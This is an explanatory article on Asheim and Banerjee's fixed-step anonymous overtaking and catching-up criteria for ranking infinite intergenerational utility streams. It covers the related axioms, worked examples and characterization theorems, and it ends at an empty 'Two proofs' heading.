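# Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up: Asheim and Banerjee's criteria for comparing infinite utility streams

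## Ranking endless futures before 2007: overtaking, catching-up and equal treatment of generations

"Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up" is a 2010 paper by the economists Geir Asheim and Kuntal Banerjee in the International Journal of Economic Theory. It is about how to rank endless sequences of utilities, with one number for each generation from the present one onwards. Asheim and Banerjee study rules that compare two sequences by their opening stretches, and count them as equally good when shuffling generations within blocks of a fixed length turns one into the other. They leave open how to compare the opening stretches, which could be done by adding up utilities or by giving priority to the worst-off, for example. They work out which axioms lead to each rule, and how the rules' rankings of sequences as "better" or "equally good" relate to one another. Most of the ideas they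 use are older than the paper, and some go back to 1965.

### Why an endless total gives no answer

A utility stream is an endless sequence x = (x1, x2, ...), in which xn is the utility of generation n. Utilitarians want to rank streams by total utility, and most want every generation to count equally. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

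The total of an endless stream is usually infinite. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) have the same infinite total, although every generation is better off in the second. Other streams, such as (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), have no total because the running total alternates between 1 and 0. According to the economist Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Ramsey brought a discount rate back into some of his investigations because many feasible paths could reach the same infinite total.

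Discounting makes the totals of bounded streams finite, but the ranking then depends on the discount rate. In a calculation that Lauwers reproduces, a dollar invested today for the benefit of period 200 must return about 16 dollars if the rate is 1.4 percent, and about 206 dollars if it is 2.7 percent. Discounting can also favor exhausting a resource. In Lauwers's forest example, the first n generations leave the forest mostly alone and live at utility 0.1, the next n cut it down and live at 1, and everyone after them has 0. The alternative is a sustainable harvest that gives every generation 0.25. On a scale where a constant stream scores its own level, discounted utility gives the sustainable plan 0.25 and the exhaustion plan about 0.30 if n is well chosen.

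### Comparing heads

Von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, and Atsumi, in an article in the same volume of the Review of Economic Studies, compared streams by their running totals, which avoids both the infinite total and the discount rate. A running total is the sum of a stream's first n entries, called its head. For example, (0, 3, 3, 3, ...) and (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) both have infinite totals. The running totals of the first are 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on, and those of the second are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on. The first stream starts behind, draws level at the third generation, and leads from the fourth onwards, so comparing heads ranks it higher.

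The idea comes in two versions, which differ in how they treat ties:

- Catching-up: x is at least as good as y if, from some generation on, every head of x is at least as good as the same head of y.
- Overtaking: x is better than y if, from some generation on, every head of x is strictly better than the same head of y. The two streams are equal if, from some generation on, every such head is equally good.

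These names vary across the literature. Lauwers's survey uses "overtaking" for what is called catching-up here, and Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, uses it for a stricter rule that requires the lower limit of the difference in running totals to be above zero. Zame's rule and overtaking as defined above differ on the streams (1, 0, 0, ...) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...). After n generations the first stream leads by 1/2ⁿ, which is always positive but shrinks towards zero, so overtaking as defined above ranks the first stream higher and Zame's rule does not.

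Neither definition requires adding utilities, because any ranking of finite lists can serve as "at least as good" for heads. Most of the work has used two such rankings. The utilitarian ranking compares sums. Leximin compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on until there is a difference. The utilitarian ranking places (0, 3) above (1, 1) because its sum is 3 rather than 2, while leximin reverses the order because the worst-off member has 0 in (0, 3) and 1 in (1, 1). Leximin also places (1, 2, 2) above (1, 1, 5), despite its smaller sum, because the worst-off tie at 1 and the second worst-off has 2 rather than 1.

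The choice matters just as much over an endless horizon. Lauwers considers three streams that all settle at 0.5 for ever. In stream A the first 3,001 generations have utility 0.3. In stream B the first 2,000 have 0.2. In stream C the first 1,000 have 0.1 and the next 1,000 have 0.3. Compared with a constant stream of 0.5, B and C each fall short by a total of 600 units and A by 600.2, so a utilitarian ranks B and C equal and A last. Leximin ranks A first, then B, then C.

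### What the rules should respect

A social welfare relation is an "at least as good as" ranking of streams that is reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). It is complete if it ranks every pair of streams, but it may leave some pairs incomparable.

Relation A is a subrelation of relation B if B keeps every strict preference and every indifference of A. B may also rank pairs that A does not. Overtaking is a subrelation of catching-up. Neither is a subrelation of a rule that ranks all streams as equal, because that rule turns their strict preferences into ties.

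Two axioms recur throughout the subject:

- Strong Pareto: if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off, the stream is strictly better. So (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...).
- Finite Anonymity: swapping the utilities of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. So (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) is as good as (1, 5, 1, 1, ...).

Overtaking and catching-up satisfy both, with either finite ranking. If one stream Pareto-dominates another, every head that includes the first improved generation is strictly better. If two streams differ by a swap of finitely many generations, every head long enough to include them all contains the same numbers in both streams, and both finite rankings ignore order.

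### The alternating pair

Now take x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The running totals are:

| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The running total for x is never below that for y and is higher at every odd generation, so catching-up ranks x strictly above y. Overtaking cannot compare them, because the ties at even generations rule out "better" and x's leads at odd generations rule out "equal". Comparing the heads by leximin gives the same pattern, because at odd generations x has one more 1 and one fewer 0 than y.

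Many people think that both verdicts are wrong and that the two streams are equally good. Kamaga, in *The Impossibility of a Fixed-step Anonymous Extension of the Catching-up Criterion*, takes this to be the ethically intuitive view, and Lauwers regards any preference for the stream whose good generations come first as a form of impatience. Catching-up has some support here, because x would have done at least as well as y if the sequence stopped at any date. But the sequence is assumed never to stop, and x's lead never exceeds 1 and exists only when the count stops in the middle of a pair.

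Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, give a sharper objection. Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, in both streams turns x into y and y into x. Catching-up therefore reverses its ranking, although both streams underwent the same reshuffling. They would rather leave the pair unranked than call x and y equal, because equality conflicts with Stationarity, the axiom that removing a first generation with the same utility in both streams should not change their ranking.

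Anyone who wants x and y to be equally good needs more than Finite Anonymity, since turning x into y moves infinitely many generations. The 1965 rules, overtaking and catching-up, don't make them equal either. They rank two streams as equally good only if the streams are identical from some point on, because if the two heads tie at generation n and again at generation n + 1, then generation n + 1 must have the same utility in both streams. Catching-up also ranks x strictly above y, so no extension of it can make them equal.

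### Why not every rearrangement can be neutral

Treating every rearrangement as neutral, including those that move infinitely many generations, does not solve the problem, as the stream x shows. Suppose we move the utility of generation 1 to generation 2, that of every even generation two places later, and that of every odd generation from the third onwards two places earlier. This uses each utility in x exactly once and gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

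Only generation 2's utility has changed, from 0 to 1. Strong Pareto ranks the new stream above x, while full anonymity ranks the two as equal, so no social welfare relation can satisfy both. The rearrangement is possible because the stream has infinitely many 1s, so the 1 in each odd place can be moved and replaced with the 1 from two places later.

Full anonymity conflicts even with principles that, unlike Strong Pareto, are not sensitive to the utility of a single generation. Lauwers compares an endlessly repeated block of ninety-nine 1s and one 0 with an endlessly repeated block of one 1 and ninety-nine 0s. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a rearrangement of the other. Full anonymity therefore ranks a world in which 99 percent of generations flourish no higher than one in which 1 percent do. With a richer range of utilities, some rearrangements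 even leave every generation strictly better off.

### Lauwers's fixed step

Lauwers (1997), in *Infinite utility*, proposed admitting the fixed-step permutations, a class that lies between the finite permutations and all permutations. A permutation is fixed-step if, for some block length k, it rearranges positions only within consecutive blocks of length k. Fixed-step Anonymity is the axiom that applying any such permutation to a stream leaves it equally good.

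For the alternating pair, k = 2 is enough. The stream x splits into blocks (1, 0), (1, 0), …, and reversing each block gives (0, 1), (0, 1), …, which is y. The axiom also implies Finite Anonymity, because if a rearrangement moves only finitely many generations, a large enough k puts them all in the first block.

The troublesome rearrangement of x, however, is not a fixed-step one. The first 2k positions of x contain k 1s for every k. In (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), they contain k + 1 when k is 2 or more, so a 1 must have moved into them from a later position. (When k = 1, nothing may move.) The same counting shows why fixed-step permutations never conflict with Strong Pareto. At every multiple of k, the heads of the two streams contain the same numbers, so if no generation has lost, none can have gained.

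### Which rearrangements Strong Pareto permits

Mitra and Basu (2007), in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Quasi-Orderings for Infinite Utility Streams*, settled the general question of which permutations can be treated as neutral under Strong Pareto. If a social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto, the permutations that it treats as neutral for every stream form a group of cyclic permutations. Conversely, for any group of cyclic permutations, there is a relation that satisfies Strong Pareto and treats every permutation in the group as neutral.

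A permutation is cyclic if each position returns to where it started after a finite number of repetitions, which may differ from one position to another. Swapping neighbours is cyclic because every position returns after two repetitions. The rearrangement behind (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is not cyclic because it sends position 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 6, and never back to 1.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, gives a short proof that indifference to a permutation conflicts with Pareto exactly when the permutation is not cyclic. A cyclic permutation splits into separate finite loops, and rearranging utilities within a finite loop cannot help one generation without hurting another. A permutation that is not cyclic contains a chain of positions that is infinite in both directions. If one half of the chain holds 0s and the other half holds 1s, shifting every utility one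 place toward the 0s makes one generation better off and none worse off.

The condition also requires the collection of permutations to be a group, which means that it contains the permutation that changes nothing, the reverse of each of its members, and the result of applying any two members in succession. Transitivity makes this necessary. Suppose one permutation swaps generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while another leaves generation 1 alone and swaps 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Both are cyclic. The first turns x into y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and the second turns x into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). If both permutations always produced equally good streams, then by transitivity y would be as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Strong Pareto rules this out, because the two streams are the same except that generation 1 has 0 in y and 1 in the other.

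Fixed-step permutations pass the test. Shuffling in blocks of 2 and then in blocks of 3 amounts to shuffling in blocks of 6, and the same reasoning works for any two block lengths. This holds because the blocks are always counted from generation 1. That rule allows the first way of pairing neighbours but excludes the second, which may well seem a little arbitrary.

Some groups of cyclic permutations larger than the fixed-step class are also compatible with Strong Pareto, but Lauwers shows that nobody can explicitly construct a largest one, to which no further permutation could be added. Kamaga counts it as a merit of the fixed-step class that it can be written down explicitly. Relaxing transitivity does not help much either. Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2014), in *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams*, consider three weaker coherence requirements and find that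 the permutations must still be cyclic, although the group condition loosens.

### Why usable criteria are incomplete

Overtaking leaves x and y unranked, but the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity and is also complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of streams. He started from an incomplete relation and used a general lemma that any such relation has a complete extension. The lemma depends on the Axiom of Choice, the assumption that one can make infinitely many selections at once without giving a rule for making them. The proof therefore gives no way to find out how the complete relation ranks any particular pair that the original relation left unranked.

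Zame showed that this does not depend on Svensson's method. His argument assumes that a complete ranking of this kind is measurable, meaning roughly that one can assign a probability to one randomly drawn stream being at least as good as another. Indifference to finite swaps, together with a theorem of probability, then implies that the first stream is strictly better with probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, the same probability applies to the second stream being strictly better. Both cannot be 1, so both are 0, and almost all pairs are equally good. Some stream is therefore exactly as good as almost all others. If every generation's utility is raised a little in a set of these equally good streams that has positive probability, Pareto makes all the raised streams strictly better than the original stream. The raised streams still have positive probability, which contradicts "almost all".

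So the ranking cannot be measurable, and nobody can prove that it exists from the axioms used in almost all of economics and classical analysis, which stop short of the full Axiom of Choice. Zame also shows that, even if such a ranking exists, nobody can describe it explicitly. His preliminary result that almost all pairs escape strict ranking even without assuming measurability is false. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a 2025 correction by Greinecker and Nielsen, gives a counterexample in which almost all pairs are strictly ranked. The results on measurability and explicit description still stand.

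Lauwers (2009; journal publication 2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route and for a much simpler world, in which every utility is either 0 or 1. A complete ranking that satisfies the two axioms would yield a non-Ramsey set, which is a family of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the family and some outside it. Proving that such a family exists requires a strong choice axiom. Lauwers borrows an image from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared a non-constructive proof to the news that a treasure exists, without its location. In this case, nobody will ever be able to describe the ranking explicitly.

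A criterion that people can apply and that satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity must therefore leave some pairs unranked, but we can choose which pairs it ranks. Fleurbaey and Michel had already used Lauwers's fixed step for this purpose in 2003, with a rule that compares heads only at multiples of some block length.

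## The fixed-step criteria of 2003 to 2010 and how they rank streams

Between 2003 and 2010, economists developed three criteria based on fixed block lengths. All three rank the alternating streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) as equally good, but they differ on some other pairs.

### Three definitions

Fleurbaey and Michel included fixed-step catching-up, which they called "type 2", in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003). Kamaga and Kojima added S-overtaking and fixed-step overtaking in *On the leximin and utilitarian overtaking criteria with extended anonymity* (2007). They trace the method of comparing heads at fixed intervals to Lauwers's *Infinite utility*.

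- Fixed-step catching-up: x is at least as good as y if there is a block length k such that, for every n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the first nk entries of x are at least as good as the first nk entries of y.
- Fixed-step overtaking: x is better than y if there is a k such that, for every n, the first nk entries of x are strictly better. The two are equal if there is a k such that, for every n, those heads are equally good.
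- S-overtaking: x is at least as good as y if there are fixed-step permutations P and Q such that Px is at least as good as Qy by ordinary overtaking. Px is the stream that results from applying P to x, and S stands for the set of all fixed-step permutations.

The block length k can differ from one pair of streams to the next. Requiring a lead at every multiple of k is no stricter than requiring one at every multiple of k from some generation on. For example, if x leads at every even generation from generation 100 onwards, then it leads at every multiple of 100.

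Fixed-step catching-up is still in use. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) defines utilitarian fixed-step catching-up alongside ordinary catching-up.

### Which finite rankings will do

Kamaga and Kojima compare heads by sums and by leximin. Asheim and Banerjee (2009) can leave the choice open because many results hold for any "proliferating" sequence of finite rankings, a notion Claude d'Aspremont introduced in 2007.

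Asheim and colleagues say that a social welfare relation extends a ranking of m generations if it agrees with that ranking whenever two streams are identical outside some set of m generations. They call a sequence of finite rankings, one for each m from 2 upwards, proliferating if every social welfare relation that extends the ranking for two generations also extends all the others. The way we settle conflicts between two generations then determines how we settle them among any finite number.

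Sums have this property. Suppose that a relation compares streams that differ for only two generations by the sum of those generations' utilities, and consider (0, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2), each followed by the same utilities. Moving 2 units from generation 2 to generation 1 turns (0, 3, 3) into (2, 1, 3), and moving 1 unit from generation 3 to generation 2 then gives (2, 2, 2). Each move affects two generations and preserves their sum, so the relation ranks the streams before and after the move as equally good. By transitivity, it also ranks (0, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2), with their shared continuation, as equally good.

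Leximin is also proliferating. Changing generations 1 and 2 from (1, 5) to (1.5, 2), and then generations 1 and 3 from (1.5, 5) to (2, 2), turns (1, 5, 5) into (2, 2, 2). Both changes are improvements under leximin for two generations, which is enough to rank (2, 2, 2) higher. A sequence that used sums for two generations and leximin for three would not be proliferating.

Asheim and colleagues also require each finite ranking to be complete, to satisfy Pareto, and not to depend on which generations hold which places in the list. The proofs below use three consequences:

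- A Pareto improvement makes a head strictly better.
- Reordering a head leaves it equally good. If a complete ranking placed (a, b) above (b, a), swapping the two generations in both lists would reverse the ranking, although the swap is not supposed to matter.
- Adding a generation with the same utility to both heads does not change how they compare. The longer and shorter heads describe the same conflict, and a relation that extends both finite rankings can give only one answer to it.

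### Why the criteria are transitive

Fixed-step catching-up is transitive. Suppose that x is at least as good as y at every multiple of k, and y is at least as good as z at every multiple of m. Then both comparisons hold at every multiple of km. With k = 4 and m = 6, for instance, both hold at every multiple of 24. Because the finite rankings are transitive, x is at least as good as z at every multiple of km. The same argument works for fixed-step overtaking, because a strict lead combined with a tie or another strict lead is still a strict lead.

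Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, identify the property that makes this possible. We can treat the multiples of k as a schedule of checkpoints. Any two such schedules share infinitely many checkpoints, which include a whole schedule of the same kind. The paper calls a collection of schedules with this property a filter base if their first checkpoints can also be as late as we like. The schedules made from multiples of a fixed number are only one example.

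Transitivity is harder to prove for S-overtaking, because comparing x with y may involve a different rearrangement of y than comparing y with z. Kamaga and Kojima therefore first compare the streams at multiples of a common block length, where all the rearrangements involved merely reorder the heads. This gives a comparison of x with z at regular intervals, which they extend to every generation by rearranging the blocks once more.

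### Putting the gains first

Asheim and Banerjee fully work out how the criteria are related, but much of this already follows from Kamaga and Kojima's results and a few short arguments. S-overtaking and fixed-step overtaking yield the same strict preferences, and fixed-step catching-up yields all of these and more. Fixed-step overtaking and fixed-step catching-up yield the same ties. S-overtaking yields all of these ties under leximin but only some under utilitarianism.

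For strict preferences, suppose that S-overtaking ranks x above y, so that Px leads Qy at every head from generation N on. If P permutes generations within blocks of length p, and Q within blocks of length q, let k = pqN. P and Q only reorder the heads that end at multiples of k, so x leads y at every multiple of k, as fixed-step overtaking requires.

In the other direction, suppose that x has a larger total than y at every multiple of k. Between those points x may fall behind, and ordinary overtaking may then be unable to rank the pair. But we can rearrange each block, in the same way for both streams, so that the generations who are better off in x come before everyone else. Here is an example with k = 3:

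| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x minus y, original order | −2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Running lead of x | −2 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| x minus y, gains first | 4 | −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Running lead of x | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The rearrangement always puts x ahead at every generation. In every block after the first, the lead starts above zero, grows as we count the gains, and then shrinks to its value at the end of the block, which is also above zero. In the first block the lead starts at zero, but x is ahead at the end, so the block must contain a gain, and that gain now comes first. The rearranged x therefore overtakes the rearranged y in the ordinary sense, and S-overtaking ranks x above y. It cannot also rank y at least as high as x, because y would then have to match or beat x at some multiple of k.

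Leximin has no running lead to add up, but the same order works. While we count the gains, each new entry is higher in x and x was already at least level, so x is ahead. For the remaining entries, we work backwards from the end of the block, where x is ahead. Suppose x is ahead at some head whose last entry is no higher in x than in y. If we raise that entry in x to y's level, x stays ahead. The two heads then end in the same utility, and removing it from both does not change the ranking, so x was already ahead one generation earlier. This argument uses only the three properties listed above, so it covers every finite ranking that has them. Asheim and colleagues use a similar argument for time-invariant overtaking, with each block sorted from the largest gain to the largest loss.

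The result makes S-overtaking much easier to apply. To establish a strict preference, we only need to find a block length at which one stream always leads, instead of searching through infinitely many pairs of permutations as the definition literally requires.

It also limits how much the choice between S-overtaking and fixed-step overtaking matters. Asheim and colleagues point out that only strict preferences can rule out a feasible stream, by ranking another feasible stream above it. The two criteria therefore always rule out the same streams, and they can differ only on whether two of the remaining streams are equally good or cannot be compared.

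### A strict preference between equal totals

Kamaga and Kojima illustrate S-overtaking with the streams x = (1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, ...) and y = (1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/9, 2/9, 2/27, ...).

| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for x | 1 | 2 | 7/3 | 8/3 | 25/9 | 26/9 |
| Total for y | 1 | 5/3 | 7/3 | 23/9 | 25/9 | 77/27 |
| Lead of x | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/27 |

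Utilitarian overtaking cannot rank the pair, because x's running total is higher than y's at even generations but equal to it at odd ones. With k = 2, only the comparisons at even generations count, so all three fixed-step criteria rank x above y. They also do so under leximin, because the worst-off generation in an even head is better off in x (1 against 2/3, then 1/3 against 2/9), although y ranks higher in the odd heads from generation 3 on.

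However, the entries of x and the entries of y both add up to 3. Someone who thinks that utilitarians should compare totals whenever the totals are finite would therefore call the streams equally good. The fixed-step criteria instead depend on whether x is ahead at each checkpoint, and a lead that shrinks towards zero still counts, as it does in ordinary overtaking.

The preference also depends on where the blocks begin. Generation 1 has utility 1 in both streams, and removing it leaves (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, ...) and (2/3, 2/3, 2/9, 2/9, ...), whose totals are equal at every even generation. Utilitarian fixed-step overtaking now ranks them as equal. Leximin reverses its ranking, since the worst-off generation in every head of even length is now better off in the second stream. It is hard to see why a generation that fares the same either way should affect the ranking, and this failure of Stationarity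 is a serious drawback of these criteria.

The example also shows why the definition of S-overtaking rearranges both streams. Swapping neighbors in y gives (2/3, 1, 2/9, 2/3, ...), and x is ahead of this stream at every generation. If we could rearrange only x, it could never get ahead of y at an odd generation, because its entries are already in descending order and no rearrangement can increase its total over the first n generations. The modified criterion would therefore not be transitive, since it would rank x above the rearranged y and the rearranged y as equal to y, but would not rank x above y.

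### Ties

Fixed-step catching-up and fixed-step overtaking rank the same pairs of streams as equal, whichever finite ranking we use. If catching-up ranks streams x and y as equal, then the head of x is at least as good as the head of y at every multiple of some k, and the head of y is at least as good as the head of x at every multiple of some m. Both hold at every multiple of km, so the heads tie there, and overtaking also ranks the streams as equal. Conversely, if overtaking ranks x and y as equal, their heads tie at every multiple of some k, which satisfies the definition of catching-up in both directions.

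S-overtaking is stricter about ties. Like ordinary overtaking, it requires equal streams to be identical from some point on, except that it allows fixed-step rearrangements. Kamaga and Kojima show that it ranks x and y as equal if and only if, for some block length k, the first blocks of x and y tie and every later block of x contains the same utilities as the corresponding block of y, in some order.

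Leximin S-overtaking and leximin fixed-step overtaking are the same criterion. Two finite lists tie under leximin only if one is a rearrangement of the other. If the heads of two streams tie at every multiple of k, then each block of k numbers in one stream is a rearrangement of the corresponding block in the other, and a fixed-step permutation turns one stream into the other. The same argument applies to any other finite ranking under which only rearrangements tie.

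Sums can tie in many other ways. Kamaga and Kojima's example compares the constant stream x = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) with y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Each consecutive pair of generations totals 1 in both streams, so utilitarian fixed-step overtaking ranks them as equal with k = 2. S-overtaking cannot compare them. It can't rank them as equal, because x contains only halves and y contains none. It also can't rank one above the other, because that would require a lead at every multiple of some k, and the totals tie at every multiple of 2k. Under leximin, x is better at every head, so even ordinary overtaking ranks x higher.

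Utilitarians have reason to find this gap in S-overtaking awkward. Suppose that the first million pairs of generations have utilities (1/2, 1/2) in one stream and (0, 1) in the other, and that everyone afterwards has the same utility in both. S-overtaking ranks these streams as equal, because the totals over those pairs tie and the remainders are identical. The same holds for any finite number of pairs. But if the pattern continues for ever, S-overtaking cannot compare the streams, even though each pair is the same as before. Fixed-step overtaking applies the same trade-off in every block.

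### What fixed-step catching-up adds

Every strict preference of fixed-step overtaking is also a strict preference of fixed-step catching-up. If x leads y at every multiple of k, then x is at least as good as y at those points, and y cannot be at least as good as x at every multiple of any m, because x leads at the multiples of km. Kamaga and Kojima note that the two criteria nevertheless differ. Catching-up also ranks x strictly above y when x is never behind at the multiples of some k, but there is no step length for which x leads at every multiple or the two streams tie at every multiple.

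The alternating pair is not such a case, because with k = 2 every comparison is a tie. We need ties that become rarer but still occur among the multiples of every number, so we place them at the factorials. Let x have utility 1 at positions j! + 1 for j = 2, 3, 4, ... (3, 7, 25, 121, ...), and let y have utility 1 at positions j! for j = 3, 4, 5, ... (6, 24, 120, ...). All other utilities are 0.

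Both totals are 0 for the first two generations. At generation 3, x goes ahead by 1, and at generation 6, y draws level. At generation 7, x goes ahead by 1 again, and at generation 24, y draws level. The totals therefore tie at the factorials (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on), and x is ahead by 1 at every other generation.

For any k, every factorial from k! onwards is a multiple of k, so x and y tie at infinitely many multiples of k. Infinitely many other multiples are not factorials, and x is ahead at those. Fixed-step overtaking therefore cannot rank x as better, which would require a k with no ties, or the two as equal, which would require a k with nothing but ties. It leaves the pair unranked, and so does S-overtaking, which has the same strict preferences and ranks no additional pairs as equal. Fixed-step catching-up ranks x above y, because x is never behind and no k makes y at least as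 good throughout. Leximin gives the same results, since a head of 0s and 1s is better under leximin exactly when it has more 1s.

It is doubtful whether x deserves to be ranked higher. If we divide the generations after the second into blocks that end at factorials (3 to 6, 7 to 24, 25 to 120 and so on), each stream has a single 1 in every block, which comes first in x and last in y. The alternating streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) differ in the same way, except that their blocks don't get longer. Anyone who regards the preference for the first alternating stream over the second as impatience can say the same about preferring x to y.

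We could also choose the factorials as checkpoints and compare heads at every factorial from some point on. This would keep every strict preference and every tie of fixed-step overtaking, because the factorials from k! onwards are all multiples of k, but it would rank x and y as equal. Rearrangements that shuffle generations within blocks ending at factorials are among the "variable-step" permutations that Demichelis and colleagues study, and their results imply that we can treat all of them as neutral without violating Strong Pareto. Fixed-step overtaking is therefore compatible with either ranking of the pair, whereas fixed-step catching-up requires us to prefer the stream whose good generations come earlier in each block.

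## Which axioms lead to which criterion: characterizations and an impossibility, 2006 to 2013

The definitions of the fixed-step criteria give no reason to adopt any of them. To find one, economists usually list axioms, which are principles that a ranking should satisfy, and then work out which rankings satisfy them all.

### What a characterization says

For a finite population, a list of axioms often leaves only one ranking. The results for infinite streams take a weaker form because the usable criteria are incomplete. In these results, a social welfare relation satisfies certain axioms if and only if a given criterion is a subrelation of it. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore accept all of that criterion's strict preferences and ties, but may rank the pairs it does not compare in any way that keeps the relation transitive.

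Kamaga and Kojima (2008), in *On the extensions of the infinite-horizon leximin and the overtaking criteria*, call such a criterion the least restrictive. It ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every relation that satisfies the axioms does. Some of these relations are complete, but nobody can describe the complete ones explicitly.

Below, x ≿ y means that x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y means that x is better, and x ~ y means that they are equally good.

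### Conflicts between two generations

Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity do not tell us whether to add utilities or to give priority to the worst-off. Two further axioms do:

- Partial Translation-Scale Invariance: if x and y are identical after some generation n, and x ≿ y, then x + a ≿ y + a for every stream a.
- Hammond Equity: if yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ for two generations i and j, and every other generation has the same utility in both streams, then x ≿ y.

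The invariance axiom expresses the view that we can compare gains and losses across generations but not levels of utility. It leads to comparing sums of utilities. Take (0, 3) and (1, 2), each followed by the same utilities. Subtracting (0, 2) from the first two entries of both streams leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good by Finite Anonymity. By the invariance axiom, adding (0, 2) back doesn't change the ranking, so the original streams are equally good too. The same steps work for any two pairs with the same sum, and Strong Pareto then ranks a larger sum higher. Because sums are proliferating, ranking pairs this way also settles conflicts among any finite number of generations.

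Hammond Equity leads to leximin. Hammond Equity makes (1.5, 3) at least as good as (1, 100), and Strong Pareto makes (2, 3) better than (1.5, 3), so (2, 3) is better than (1, 100). Comparing sums puts (1, 100) above (2, 3), so no relation that satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity can satisfy both of the new axioms.

### From heads to whole streams

These axioms only settle conflicts among finitely many generations. To settle conflicts among infinitely many, we need an axiom that connects the ranking of heads to the ranking of whole streams. We write x[n] for the stream that starts with the first n entries of x and continues with zeros.

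- Weak Consistency: if x[n] ≻ y[n] for every n from some generation on, then x ≻ y. If x[n] ~ y[n] for every n from some generation on, then x ~ y.
- Strong Consistency: if x[n] ≿ y[n] for every n from some generation on, then x ≿ y. If, in addition, x[n] ≻ y[n] for infinitely many n, then x ≻ y.
- Weak Fixed-Step Consistency: if there is a k such that x[nk] ≻ y[nk] for every n = 1, 2, 3, ..., then x ≻ y. If there is a k such that x[nk] ~ y[nk] for every n, then x ~ y.

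Basu and Mitra used the weak and strong versions in 2007, and Kamaga and Kojima added the fixed-step version, which resembles an earlier axiom of Fleurbaey and Michel. Given Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and one of the two-generation axioms, replacing the zeros with any other common continuation would give the same comparison.

Weak Consistency closely resembles the definition of overtaking, Strong Consistency that of catching-up, and the fixed-step version that of fixed-step overtaking. These axioms are therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that streams should be compared by their heads. The theorems are more useful for showing what else each criterion depends on and which axioms are incompatible.

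### The theorems

Asheim and Tungodden (2004) and Basu and Mitra (2007) characterized ordinary overtaking by Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity, a two-generation axiom, and Weak Consistency or a close equivalent. Replacing the consistency axiom with Strong Consistency gave them catching-up. Banerjee's 2006 theorem and Kamaga and Kojima's four theorems cover the fixed-step criteria. Every row of the table also requires Strong Pareto.

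| Least restrictive criterion | Anonymity | Two-generation axiom | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee's utilitarian relation | Fixed-step | Translation-Scale Invariance | None |
| Utilitarian S-overtaking | Fixed-step | Translation-Scale Invariance | Weak |
| Leximin S-overtaking | Fixed-step | Hammond Equity | Weak |
| Utilitarian fixed-step overtaking | Finite | Translation-Scale Invariance | Weak Fixed-Step |
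| Leximin fixed-step overtaking | Finite | Hammond Equity | Weak Fixed-Step |

Banerjee's relation ranks x at least as high as y if, for some n, a fixed-step rearrangement of x has at least as large a total as y over the first n generations and leaves no later generation worse off than in y. This last condition is hard to meet. For example, Banerjee compares u = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, ...), which adds up to 7/3, with v = (1, 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16, ...), which adds up to 8/3. The relation does not rank them, although utilitarians should clearly prefer v. Adding Weak Consistency ranks v above u, because v has the larger running total from generation 2 onwards. Kamaga and Kojima note that S-overtaking ranks any two streams with different finite totals by those totals.

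Weak Consistency also has a drawback for utilitarians, because it makes (1, 0, 0, ...) strictly better than (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), although both add up to 1. Anyone who wants streams with equal finite totals to tie must therefore reject Weak Consistency and every criterion that satisfies it.

The two leximin rows describe the same criterion, but the two utilitarian rows describe different ones. Utilitarian S-overtaking violates Weak Fixed-Step Consistency because it leaves (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) unranked, although their heads have equal sums at every even generation.

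### Two proofs

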